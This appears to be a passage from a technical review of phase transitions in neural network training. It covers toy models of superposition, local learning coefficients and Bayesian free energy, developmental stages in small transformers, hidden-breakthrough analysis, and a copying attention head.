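The change is easiest to calculate with two equally important features and one hidden dimension. The network can store one feature, with *W* = [1, 0], or both in opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1]. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active, which is one minus the sparsity. Storing one feature and always outputting the average for the other gives an expected loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Storing both, with zero biases, gives a loss of *p*²/3, because errors occur only when both features are active.

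| Probability that a feature is active | Loss when storing one | Loss when storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.6 | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57. At that point, the second weight of the better solution jumps from 0 to −1, and the lowest achievable loss has a corner. Optimising the biases would move the crossing point somewhat, but the jump would remain. Elhage and colleagues confirmed a first-order transition of this kind in a calculation that also varied the features' relative importance. The networks they trained at each setting showed a similar pattern.

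The rule that finite systems have no sharp transitions applies to averages over all possible arrangements at a temperature above absolute zero. This small model can jump because the calculation keeps only the best arrangement, as a physicist would at absolute zero. Trained networks don't always find that arrangement. In one experiment with five features, the best solution changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs when one feature became about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Gradient descent often ended in the worse solution, so Elhage and colleagues trained several networks at each setting and kept the one with the lowest loss.

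In these experiments the control parameter is sparsity, which differs from one trained network to the next. Elhage and colleagues also described jumps within a single training run, where sparsity stays fixed. They tracked the fraction of a dimension dedicated to each feature. For some features this fraction jumped, and the loss dropped at the same moments. They suspected that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many such small jumps, but their evidence comes only from toy models.

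### Polygons as critical points

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied BERT) examined the version with two hidden dimensions in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active in each input. Their main case has six features, so the network has 12 weights and 6 biases. They derived an exact formula for its expected loss and used it to find critical points.

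At many of these points, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon represents five and the network always outputs zero for the sixth. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points and don't claim that the list is complete. In their labels for the variants, each plus sign means that the network always outputs the average value, 1/12, for a feature that has no arrow, and each minus sign means that one corner's bias is so negative that the output for its feature is always zero.

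### The local learning coefficient

Chen and colleagues compared the complexity of these polygons using singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In a regular model, different weights give different predictions, and the loss rises in every direction from the best weights. Neural networks are singular models because their weights can change in some directions without affecting the outputs.

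The local learning coefficient (LLC), written *λ*, measures how much of this freedom there is near a local minimum of the loss. As a small tolerance *ε* shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ*. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², this volume is a length proportional to *ε*^(1/2), so *λ* is 1/2. For the flatter loss *w*⁴, it is proportional to *ε*^(1/4), so *λ* is 1/4. A lower LLC means a more degenerate solution, which is simpler in the sense that its weights can be specified less precisely.

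In the simplest cases, *λ* is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, but the other 17 directions raise it, so its LLC is 8.5. For the pentagon, changing the two weights and one bias of the unused feature also has no effect on the loss, so only 14 directions raise it and its LLC is 7.

Nobody can count directions like this in most networks, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Chen and colleagues used an estimator from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Starting from the weights of interest, the program repeatedly takes small gradient steps with random noise added, and a pull towards the starting point keeps it nearby. It then compares the average loss along this path with the loss at the start:

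estimated *λ* = *n* · (average loss − starting loss) / ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of training samples. If *n* is 1,000 and the noise raises the average loss by 0.05, the estimate is about 7.2. On flatter ground the same procedure raises the loss less and gives a lower estimate.

The estimates are rough. Chen and colleagues got 7.7 for the pentagon (exact value 7), 9.0 for the hexagon (exact value 8.5), and 9.9 for the pentagon with one plus (exact value also 8.5). At critical points with high loss, the path sometimes moved into a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. For their reference values, they chose the step size by hand and discarded most such paths, but they used one fixed setting for estimates during training.

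Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampling needed tuning to be numerically stable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge. It offers an exact method, but only for models with two parameters.

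### A run from one polygon to another

Chen and colleagues define a dynamical transition as a movement of the weights from near one critical point to near another, without passing close to a third. The definition doesn't specify how near the weights have to be.

The paper's main example passes through three critical points. The losses in the table follow from the paper's formula, and the LLCs are the paper's estimates, tuned separately for each type of critical point.

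| Stage | Features represented | Loss | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with two pluses and one minus | Three, with a constant guess for two others | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| Square with one plus | Four, with a constant guess for one other | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| Pentagon | Five | 0.069 | 7.7 |

The loss plateaus at each stage and falls quickly between stages, while the LLC estimated during the run jumps up with each drop. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". They know what the network represents at each plateau, so the pattern is also good evidence that the network's internal structure changes.

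However, the set-up makes such runs more likely. Chen and colleagues started training close to a square so that it would pass through critical points with high loss. Even so, at most eight of 30 random seeds produced a transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior for a dataset of 100 examples, and these runs also spent long periods at the losses of known critical points. Neither experiment shows how often a network with ordinary random starting weights would go through the same stages.

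### Why the more complex region needs more data

The Bayesian definition involves no training run. With *n* samples, the posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−*nL*), where *L* is its loss, here a negative log probability per sample. To compare two regions of weights, one adds up this quantity over each.

Only weights whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the region's minimum contribute much to the sum. By the definition of the LLC, their volume is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*λ*). The total for the region is therefore about e^(−*nL*) · *n*^(−*λ*), where *L* is now the region's lowest loss. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

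*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*.

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. Watanabe's full formula has further terms, which matter less as *n* grows.

In an invented example, region A has a loss of 0.10 and a *λ* of 2. Region B fits the data better, with a loss of 0.09, but is more complex, with a *λ* of 5.

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Share of probability in B |
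|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 124.5 | 0.002% |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 218.0 | 6% |
| 2,325 | 248.0 | 248.0 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 316.0 | 310.0 | 99.7% |

Region B becomes more probable than region A near *n* = 2,300. At 100 samples, B's better fit makes each of its best weight settings only about 2.7 times as probable as A's best, but A has 100³, or one million, times as many settings that fit almost as well as its best. On a log scale, B's advantage in fit grows by 0.01 with every sample, while its disadvantage in volume, 3 ln *n*, grows more and more slowly. With enough data, the advantage in fit therefore exceeds the disadvantage in volume.

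B's share rises rapidly but continuously, from 10% at about 2,070 samples to 90% at about 2,580. If the gaps in loss and in *λ* were both a hundred times larger, B would still overtake the other region at the same number of samples, but the rise from 10% to 90% would take only about five samples. The change can therefore sharpen as the differences between regions grow, much as a physical transition sharpens with the size of the system.

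Chen and colleagues tested the theory on the pentagon and the hexagon. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.04819 compared with 0.06874, but its LLC is higher by 1.5. With these numbers, the short formula predicts the exchange at about 445 samples. They then added a constant for the prior, which favours small weights and so penalises the hexagon's longer arrows. This raised the prediction to 601. To check it, they drew thousands of weight settings from the posterior at each dataset size and sorted them by shape. On average over ten datasets per size, the hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 samples.

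The agreement is good evidence that a Bayesian transition occurs in this model, but the constant has a large enough effect that the exact number deserves less confidence. Sampling also matched the theory in versions with fewer features. With five, the pentagon overtook the square, and with four, the square dominated at every dataset size. Chen and colleagues caution against relying on the comparison below 400 samples, where many of the sampled weights were far from any known critical point. At 4,000 samples, the sampler got stuck near its starting points. Sampling is therefore a reliable check only for a limited range of dataset sizes, even for a network with 18 parameters.

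### A hypothesis linking the two kinds

The plateaus in training and the concentrations of posterior probability correspond to the same polygons. This led Chen and colleagues to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, there should also be a sample size at which the region around the second point overtakes the region around the first in posterior probability. The hypothesis doesn't include the converse, because a barrier of high loss might keep training from moving between two regions even if their ranking in the posterior reverses.

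Chen and colleagues observed eight kinds of dynamical transition, and in all of them the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. The free-energy formula suggested a matching reversal in six cases, and the analysis of the other two was inconclusive. The predicted reversals also come in the same order as the transitions. For the run in the table, the reversals are predicted at roughly 190 and 380 samples. Some runs went on from the pentagon to the pentagon with one plus, and the reversal for that step is predicted at about 1,600. But the first two numbers are in the range where Chen and colleagues advise caution, and the first also depends on rough LLC estimates.

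The evidence is weaker than it appears from the list of matches. Sampling confirmed the six-feature transition from pentagon to hexagon, but that transition never occurred in training. The reversals that correspond to observed training transitions come from the formula instead. Seven of the eight transitions start at a square, where the loss function is not smooth enough for the standard theory to apply directly.

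A reversal in the ranking can also fall far short of a phase transition in the physicist's sense. At 1,600 samples, the hexagon already holds almost all the posterior probability. By the same formula, the pentagon and its variant each hold less than a hundred-millionth of it when they swap ranks. Under the hypothesis, this swap is a Bayesian transition, even though almost all the probability stays with the hexagon.

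The Bayesian theory is not the only possible explanation for rising complexity during training. As Chen and colleagues discuss, deep linear networks tend to learn simple solutions before complex ones, and explanations of this tendency analyze gradient descent directly. The hypothesis predicts the opposing staircases, but they could occur even if it were false.

### Training steps are not samples

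Even if every dynamical transition had a Bayesian counterpart, that would not explain why training makes the transition, because the number of samples is fixed during a run. In the example above, the network trained on the same 1,000 samples throughout, so its posterior stayed the same while its weights changed.

That run also shows that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling can lead to different solutions. The run ended at the pentagon, but with 1,000 samples the hexagon dominates the posterior, and the free-energy formula gives the pentagon less than a thousandth of the probability.

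Later work treats this gap as open. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood way of learning with singular models and lists SGD as a separate method. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shapes networks, notes that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights most probable under the posterior. It still considers the theory a useful guide to how structure forms, citing several later experiments.

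*Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes a more direct connection. It models the long-run distribution of weights under SGD as a version of the posterior, adjusted for how accessible different regions are, which the LLC determines. This could explain why training and the posterior are similar but not identical. But the antecedent hypothesis is about the order of events in a single run, which a long-run distribution doesn't explain by itself.

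According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little prior reason to expect methods like SGD to favour singular solutions, but more and more experiments suggest that they do. Researchers have proved this preference in particular settings, such as models that are quadratic in their parameters. The two-factor model discussed earlier is one such model.

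The staircase pattern has appeared in other systems too, including small language models. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's own, and proved that a generalised posterior over the agent's strategies involves the same trade-off between performance and the LLC.

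In the experiment, an agent learned to reach a piece of cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random position in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese on the way when it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change of strategy, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

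This shows that the staircase is not limited to polygons. But it is again a pattern in training, and a theorem about a posterior doesn't prove that training must behave the same way. Elliott and colleagues still cite the 2023 toy-model paper as verification of the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but they call the connection to stages in SGD training, including in transformers, a conjecture.

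## Small language models: internal changes that the loss curve hardly shows

In the toy model of superposition, the loss drops visibly at each transition, but the loss of a real language model usually falls smoothly. The model may be improving gradually, or it may be going through many sudden changes that average out. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to measure something other than the average loss, such as the local learning coefficient (LLC), the losses of separate groups of examples, or statistics of the weights.

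### How sharp changes add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model can lower its loss by 1 in total, and learns each skill along the s-shaped curve of the two-factor model with a target of 1. Each skill then takes about 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90% learned, which is 4.4% of a 50-unit run. The table gives the loss remaining near the middle of such a run when the whole improvement comes from one skill, from five skills learned 10 units apart, or from fifty skills learned one unit apart.

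| Time | One skill | Five skills | Fifty skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 26 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 28 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With five skills, the loss curve is a staircase, with one step in this window. With fifty, the loss falls by 0.02 per unit of time, and its slope varies by only about 0.2% away from the ends of the run, although the model learns each skill as quickly as before. If the later skills matter for fewer predictions, the total loss flattens over time and looks like an ordinary loss curve.

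A single gradual process could produce the same line, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence for hidden sudden changes, or against them.

### Reading stages from the LLC

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. The LLC is their measure of how degenerate the loss is near the current weights. One transformer is the language model with about three million weights that Murfet described to Filan. It has two attention layers and no MLP layers, and it trained on varied text for 50,000 steps. The other has about 50,000 weights and solves artificial regression problems.

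They divided each run at plateaus in the LLC curve, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling. To find these plateaus, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero, or came closest to zero and was within a chosen tolerance. They based this method on an analogy with Bayesian transitions between solutions with different LLCs.

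The procedure runs automatically once the settings are fixed, but the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the tolerance and the choice of a logarithmic time axis. In theory, the LLC is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and weights in the middle of training are rarely at one. The estimates were stable when the sampler was kept close to its starting point, but Hoogland and colleagues treat the reason as an open problem.

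The language model's run has five stages. The third column of numbers gives the average change in loss per doubling of the step count during each stage, counting from step 1.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in loss per doubling | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | −0.24 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | −0.43 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −0.47 | −1.6 |
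| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | −0.22 | +1.8 |

In each stage from LM2 to LM4, the loss falls at nearly the same average rate per doubling of training steps, so the stage averages lie close to a straight line when steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. Over the same steps, the LLC rises, falls and rises again. LM3 would be the easiest stage to miss, since it accounts for only 4% of the total fall in loss.

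With the boundaries in place, the researchers looked for changes in the model that coincided with them:

- *LM1.* The model learns which token tends to follow which. Near the end of the stage, its predictions come within 0.3 of the best possible match to the frequencies of token pairs.
- *LM2.* The model starts to use information about each token's position. Removing this information now raises the loss, which it did not do before. The model also gets much better at common sequences of three and four tokens.
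- *LM3.* Two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token.
- *LM4.* Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the in-context learning score improves.
- *LM5.* They found no significant change.

The test in LM2 is an ablation, so it shows that the model depends on positional information. The evidence for the heads is that their scores change at about the right time. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection between degeneracy and structure to future work. They also chose what to measure knowing what earlier work had found in such models, and with enough measures, something will change in almost any window. Comparing the real boundaries with randomly placed ones would show whether the match is better than chance.

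LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, so the small fall in the LLC during LM3 is unlikely to be only noise. Its cause is unknown, but Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may involve interactions between heads.

### A model that gets simpler and more fragile

The regression model receives a sequence of inputs, each a list of numbers, with their outputs. The outputs follow a hidden linear rule plus some noise, and the model predicts the output for the next input. Each sequence has a new rule, so the model must infer it from the examples.

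| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 |

In LR1, the model learns to answer close to zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. In LR2, it learns to use them. The loss curve clearly shows where each stage ends.

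LR3 and LR4 take up more than half of the run but account for less than 5% of the fall in loss. During these stages, the model keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its last layer normalisation, a component that rescales the signal, go to zero. The model's output then depends on only a few dimensions of the signal, and many other weights no longer affect it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

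This is the paper's best example of a change that the loss curve hardly shows. The model's behaviour on unusual inputs gets worse while its loss on ordinary ones improves slightly. Both falls in the LLC are well above the noise, since repeated estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.2. The rise in LR5 is not well above the noise, and no change in behaviour or structure was found there.

Curvature statistics, another measure of the loss landscape, describe how sharply the loss bends around the current weights. They showed only one of the four boundaries.

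The paper calls these periods "developmental stages" and uses "transition" for shifts of the posterior and for the rapid changes in the earlier toy model. The main text doesn't explain this choice, but it fits the paper's stated expectation that changes in larger models may be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. "Stage" is also more accurate for what the method finds, because the stages cover the whole run. Each is a period between two pauses and need not contain a sudden event.

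### The objection of July 2024

In July 2024, some participants in a forum discussion of singular learning theory took an earlier version of this work as evidence that training has discrete phases. A commenter objected that the phases are only roughly discrete, and argued that multi-component learning fully explains the results, makes stronger predictions and is easier to reason about. On this account, some abilities of a tiny language model depend on other components, and a phase begins when those components become available. For example, predicting common three-token sequences requires positional information, and induction requires a previous-token head.

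The paper's data support calling the stages "roughly discrete", since some changes cross stage boundaries. Attention to the previous token starts to rise in some heads during LM2, and in the two heads that matter it rises through LM3 and LM4. The heads that later form the induction circuit begin to pass information to one another in LM2, before this is visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The collapse of the normalisation weights also crosses the boundary between LR3 and LR4.

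Multi-component learning also fits the order of events in the language model, but the commenter was explaining results that were already known, and the argument doesn't specify when each event should happen. It also explains little about LR3 and LR4, because it describes how abilities arise from components that have to be learned together, and in those stages the model loses an ability and much of its machinery.

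In a reply, one of the paper's co-authors described using the free-energy formula in mid-2023 to predict stages in which the loss stays about constant while the LLC falls. If two regions of weights have the same loss, the formula favours the one with the lower LLC. The experiments then showed one such stage in the language model and two in the regression model. This is evidence for the theory, because the prediction came first and contradicted the usual picture of growing complexity. But the co-author predicted only that such stages exist, not when they would begin. Hoogland and colleagues still list a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

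The commenter also thought that any test for large changes in the network would have detected the stages in the language model. That may be true of bigrams and induction heads, which researchers already knew to look for, but it is less convincing for LR4. Testing the model on large inputs or plotting the normalisation weights would have revealed the change, but, as the co-author replied, one could plot thousands of things and there is no obvious reason to pick these.

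#### How long a transition lasts

One participant in the dispute expected most phase transitions to take relatively few training steps. The commenter answered that all known cases, in the loose sense of s-shaped loss curves, seem to span a fairly large share of training when steps are measured on a log scale, perhaps more than 5%.

The commenter's lower limit of 5%, which had a question mark after it, is not reliable. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 50,000, LM2 takes up 18% of the width, LM4 6% and LM3 only 2.5%. LM3 is a doubtful exception to the limit, because the previous-token heads keep forming in LM4, and the two stages together take up 9%. Two cases from other work are clearer exceptions. BERT's steep fall in loss takes up about 3% of such an axis, and the sudden drop in test loss in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network takes up at most about 4%.

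The commenter also used a logarithmic axis, while the other participant used one that was linear in training steps. LM1 fills 63% of the logarithmic axis but only 1.8% of the training steps, while LM4 fills 6% and 17%. Early changes therefore look longer on the logarithmic axis than on the linear one, and late changes look shorter. The logarithmic share also depends on the first step plotted. If the axis starts at step 100, LM3 takes up 4% of it instead of 2.5%.

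#### Changes everywhere at once

The most important objection for larger models is that phase transitions may be happening everywhere all the time. The commenter wrote that performance is often an average of a great many s-shaped curves, and that the behaviours that matter for safety are probably spread over a large share of the weights. Researchers would then need a way to divide the model into parts that change separately, and it isn't obvious that such a method exists.

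The co-author accepted this concern and pointed to new work that estimates the LLC for selected parts of a model. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up in the LLC of a whole model. They cite this later work as more detailed, since it estimates the LLC separately for different components and kinds of data.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

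Splitting up an average loss can also reveal changes that it hides. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples whose losses change at the same times, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill. They use the word "breakthrough" and describe "phase transition" as a colloquial name for the same thing.

Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves is limited because one prediction may need several skills. In 347 + 285, predicting the tens digit requires adding 4 and 8 and carrying 1 from the ones. The loss curve for that digit mixes the effects of learning both skills.

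Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), therefore splits each example's loss further, by direction of movement in the space of weights:

1. At successive checkpoints, it finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions it has already found. Directions along which the average loss doesn't fall over training are discarded as mere oscillation.
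2. For each example, it multiplies the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved that way, and adds a small correction for curvature. If the slope is −3 and the weights move by 0.02, that direction contributes −0.06.
3. It adds up these contributions over training, which gives each example one "projected loss" curve per direction.
4. For each direction, a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar curves.

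They tried this on a transformer with nine million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The table shows the highest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters whose breakthrough came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss was already flat.

| What the clusters used | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
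| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Clustering ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit's position but not whether there was a carry. Two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time, so the 51% for carrying is little better than chance. The best POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74% of them. This is good evidence that POLCA's split separates a skill that ordinary loss curves mix with others.

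The evidence that the model learned carrying suddenly is weaker. Random directions separated carries almost as well but produced few late breakthroughs, so the late dates depend on the choice of directions. The rule for dating a breakthrough, also used for BERT, returns a date even for a gentle curve. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also removed the examples whose projected loss rose, on average nearly half of all examples, so we should expect the remaining curves to fall.

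A sudden change in projected loss can also occur without a sudden improvement in the model's abilities, because movement along one direction can cancel the effect of movement along another. In a 40-million-weight language model trained on Wikipedia, some clusters moved in opposite ways along the same direction. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another contained similar phrases that don't, such as list items.

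That experiment still found many clusters that make grammatical sense. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster in which one or two parts of speech could describe each position. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss changed abruptly while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. The researchers assigned the final labels partly by judgement and did not test the directions by intervening on them.

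The method needs closely spaced checkpoints and expensive curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

### Hidden states inferred from the weights

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained the same network with 40 random seeds and recorded 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread. They left out the loss. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. In this model, training is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical statistics and its own probabilities of leading to the others. The fitted model maps the routes that training can take.

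A hidden Markov model divides any training run into states, so the states on such a map are not evidence of sudden changes. An image classifier learned smoothly, and almost identically with every seed, yet its map still had several states in a row. Forks in a map are more informative because they show that runs with the same settings develop differently.

The map for modular addition branched right after the network memorised the training examples. Some runs went straight to the state in which the network generalises, while others passed through one or two additional states and took thousands of epochs longer. The fastest route began with a moderate fall in the size of the weights, and the slower routes began with a smaller or larger one. The runs therefore separated well before the test loss dropped.

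Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning. In modular addition, the share of time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in how long runs took to generalise. Part of this fit probably follows from the measure itself, because a run that generalises late has less time left to spend in the final state. They also point out that this is not a forecast, since the calculation uses the complete run. The LLC stages, too, can be identified only in retrospect, because a plateau is recognisable only once the curve has moved past it.

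The detours can change with the network's design and training, even when the task stays the same. When Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation to the modular addition network and used smaller batches, it learned about 30 times faster, the forks disappeared, and the delay between memorising and generalising became much shorter. Removing two stabilising components from the image classifier split its single route into a fast one and a slow one.

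## A copying attention head: a phase transition in the physicist's sense

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token, as the first head of an induction circuit does. For this network, which is much simpler than a small language model, the paper provides a control parameter and a limit in which the transition becomes sharp. The stages in small language models lack both. The control parameter is the amount of training data, so each point on the paper's main plots represents networks that have finished training on a given amount of data.

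### The task and the two attention patterns

The network reads sequences of *L* random tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. In the main experiments, *L* is 25 and *V* is 5. At each position, the network must output the token one place earlier, except at the first position, where it must output the last token. For the sequence C A D B, the correct output is B C A D.

The network has one layer with one head, which can attend to every position, including later ones. Lavie and colleagues compare two versions. *Softmax attention*, the usual kind, converts the scores at each position into positive shares that add up to 1. *Linear attention* only divides the scores by *L*, so the head can also give a position zero or negative attention. Theorists often study linear attention because it is easier to analyse.

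With 25 tokens, the attention matrix has 625 entries. The task treats all positions alike, which lets Lavie and colleagues describe the matrix with only two numbers:

attention = *u* · (uniform pattern) + *c* · (copying pattern).

The uniform pattern spreads attention equally over every position, and the copying pattern puts all attention on the previous position. The numbers *u* and *c* are the order parameters. If both are zero, the head contributes nothing. If only *u* is large, the head averages the whole sequence, so its output carries information about how often each token occurs but not about which one came just before. If *c* is much larger than *u*, the head copies.

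With softmax attention, the shares must add up to 1, so *c* determines *u*. For 25 tokens, the previous position gets 4% of the attention when *c* = 0, the same as any other position, and 100% when *c* = 5.

### The action as a landscape

Many settings of the weights produce the same attention pattern. For each pattern, Lavie and colleagues add up the posterior probability of all the settings that produce it, which gives a posterior over patterns. They call the negative logarithm of this posterior the *action*. The action is a function of *u* and *c*, and the most probable pattern is the one that minimizes it.

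Two opposing terms shape this landscape. The prior favours small weights and so raises the action of strongly structured patterns. The data term lowers the action of patterns that predict the correct tokens. Its influence grows with the number of training sequences, so adding data can move the lowest point.

How it moves determines the type of transition. Lavie and colleagues explain this with simple polynomials, and the coefficients here are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Let *m* be an order parameter and *r* a parameter that falls as the amount of data grows.

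- *Second-order.* The landscape is *rm*²/2 + *m*⁴/4. While *r* is positive, the lowest point is at *m* = 0. Once *r* is negative, there are two equally low points at *m* = ±√(−*r*). They are at ±0.1 when *r* is −0.01 and at ±0.5 when *r* is −0.25, so *m* grows continuously from zero.
- *First-order.* The landscape is *rm*²/2 − *m*⁴ + *m*⁶. At *r* = 0.6 there is already a valley away from zero, but the one at zero is deeper. At *r* = 0.5 they are equally deep, and below that the outer valley is deeper. The preferred value of *m* jumps from 0 to about 0.71 in size, although the landscape itself changes smoothly.

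### One jump with softmax, two slower changes with linear attention

The two versions of the network develop differently as the dataset grows:

| Training sequences | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Uniform, its default | Head contributes nothing |
| 100 | Still uniform | Uniform |
| About 300 | Jumps to copying | Copying begins to grow |
| 800 | Copying | Copying |

With softmax attention, the landscape has one valley with weak copying and another with strong copying. The strong-copying valley becomes the deeper one near 300 sequences, causing a first-order transition in which *c* jumps and the loss drops abruptly.

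With linear attention, *u* first grows continuously from zero, which is a second-order transition. By the formula, this growth starts at about 23 sequences. The paper gives a figure of about 100 when describing its experiments, but elsewhere it reports that the attention pattern becomes nonzero at around 20, which agrees with the formula. The loss falls quickly, plateaus, and then falls again more slowly as the head changes from averaging to copying. The calculated scale for this second change is about 322 sequences, and beyond roughly 400, *u* declines while *c* rises.

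The second change is only a crossover. Reversing the signs of both *u* and *c* leaves the action unchanged, and the first transition breaks this symmetry by selecting one sign. From then on, a nonzero *u* tilts the landscape in the direction of *c*, so *c* is already slightly above zero before it starts to grow quickly. The tilt has the same effect as an external field on a magnet. In the second-order example above, a tilt of 0.1 changes the preferred values as follows:

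| *r* | *m* without a tilt | *m* with a tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

With the tilt, *m* rises quickly but has no corner. The loss curve for linear attention therefore has two drops separated by a plateau, and only the first is a phase transition.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that the first-order transition gives no warning, which makes the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". Before a second-order transition, by contrast, the landscape flattens and the order parameter fluctuates more and more. The conclusion about first-order transitions seems too strong, because the copying valley exists before it becomes the deeper one, even though their theory shows that *c* itself need not give a warning. An experimenter who knew what to look for could test for the valley by starting a network in the copying pattern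 and seeing whether it stays there.

### Checking the theory against trained networks

Lavie and colleagues tested the theory in two ways, with ten networks for each dataset size. They first trained each network with Adam, then sampled from the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. Rubin and colleagues used a similar method.

Both sets of networks closely matched the predicted values of *u* and *c*. With softmax attention, the two patterns accounted for almost all of the learned attention. With linear attention, the sampled networks partly used other patterns between 300 and 600 sequences, but the two patterns still accounted for more than 80% of the learned attention.

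The two checks are less independent than they appear, because every sampling run started from the weights that Adam had found. In theory the starting point doesn't matter, but a sampler can take a very long time to move from one minimum to another. With linear attention, Adam sometimes ended in a worse local minimum, and Lavie and colleagues left those runs out of the Adam results based on their loss, not on how well they matched the theory. The softmax comparison is more convincing because every run reached the lowest minimum, so none had to be left out.

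The theory also predicts how the boundaries move with the length of the sequences and the size of the vocabulary:

| Change | Approximate growth in the data needed |
|---|---|
| Linear: uniform attention appears | *V*² |
| Linear: copying takes over | *L*^(3/2) · *V*^(1/2) |
| Softmax: jump to copying | *L* · (ln *L*)² |

Lavie and colleagues trained networks over a range of values for both settings and found that the loss dropped close to the predicted boundaries. This is stronger evidence than a match at a single pair of values, which a theory with several adjustable constants could fit by chance.

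### Why a time scale doesn't identify a transition

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives how long an induction head takes to form during training in a simplified two-layer transformer that reads *N* pairs of items and labels. The output weight emerges after a time proportional to *N*, and the two attention weights after times proportional to *N*². These results are tight, meaning each time is always between two fixed multiples of *N* or *N*².

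Lavie and colleagues point out that such results can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, because either can have a tight time scale. A time scale gives the position of a change on the axis. Distinguishing the two also requires knowing how the width of the change, relative to that position, varies as the system grows.

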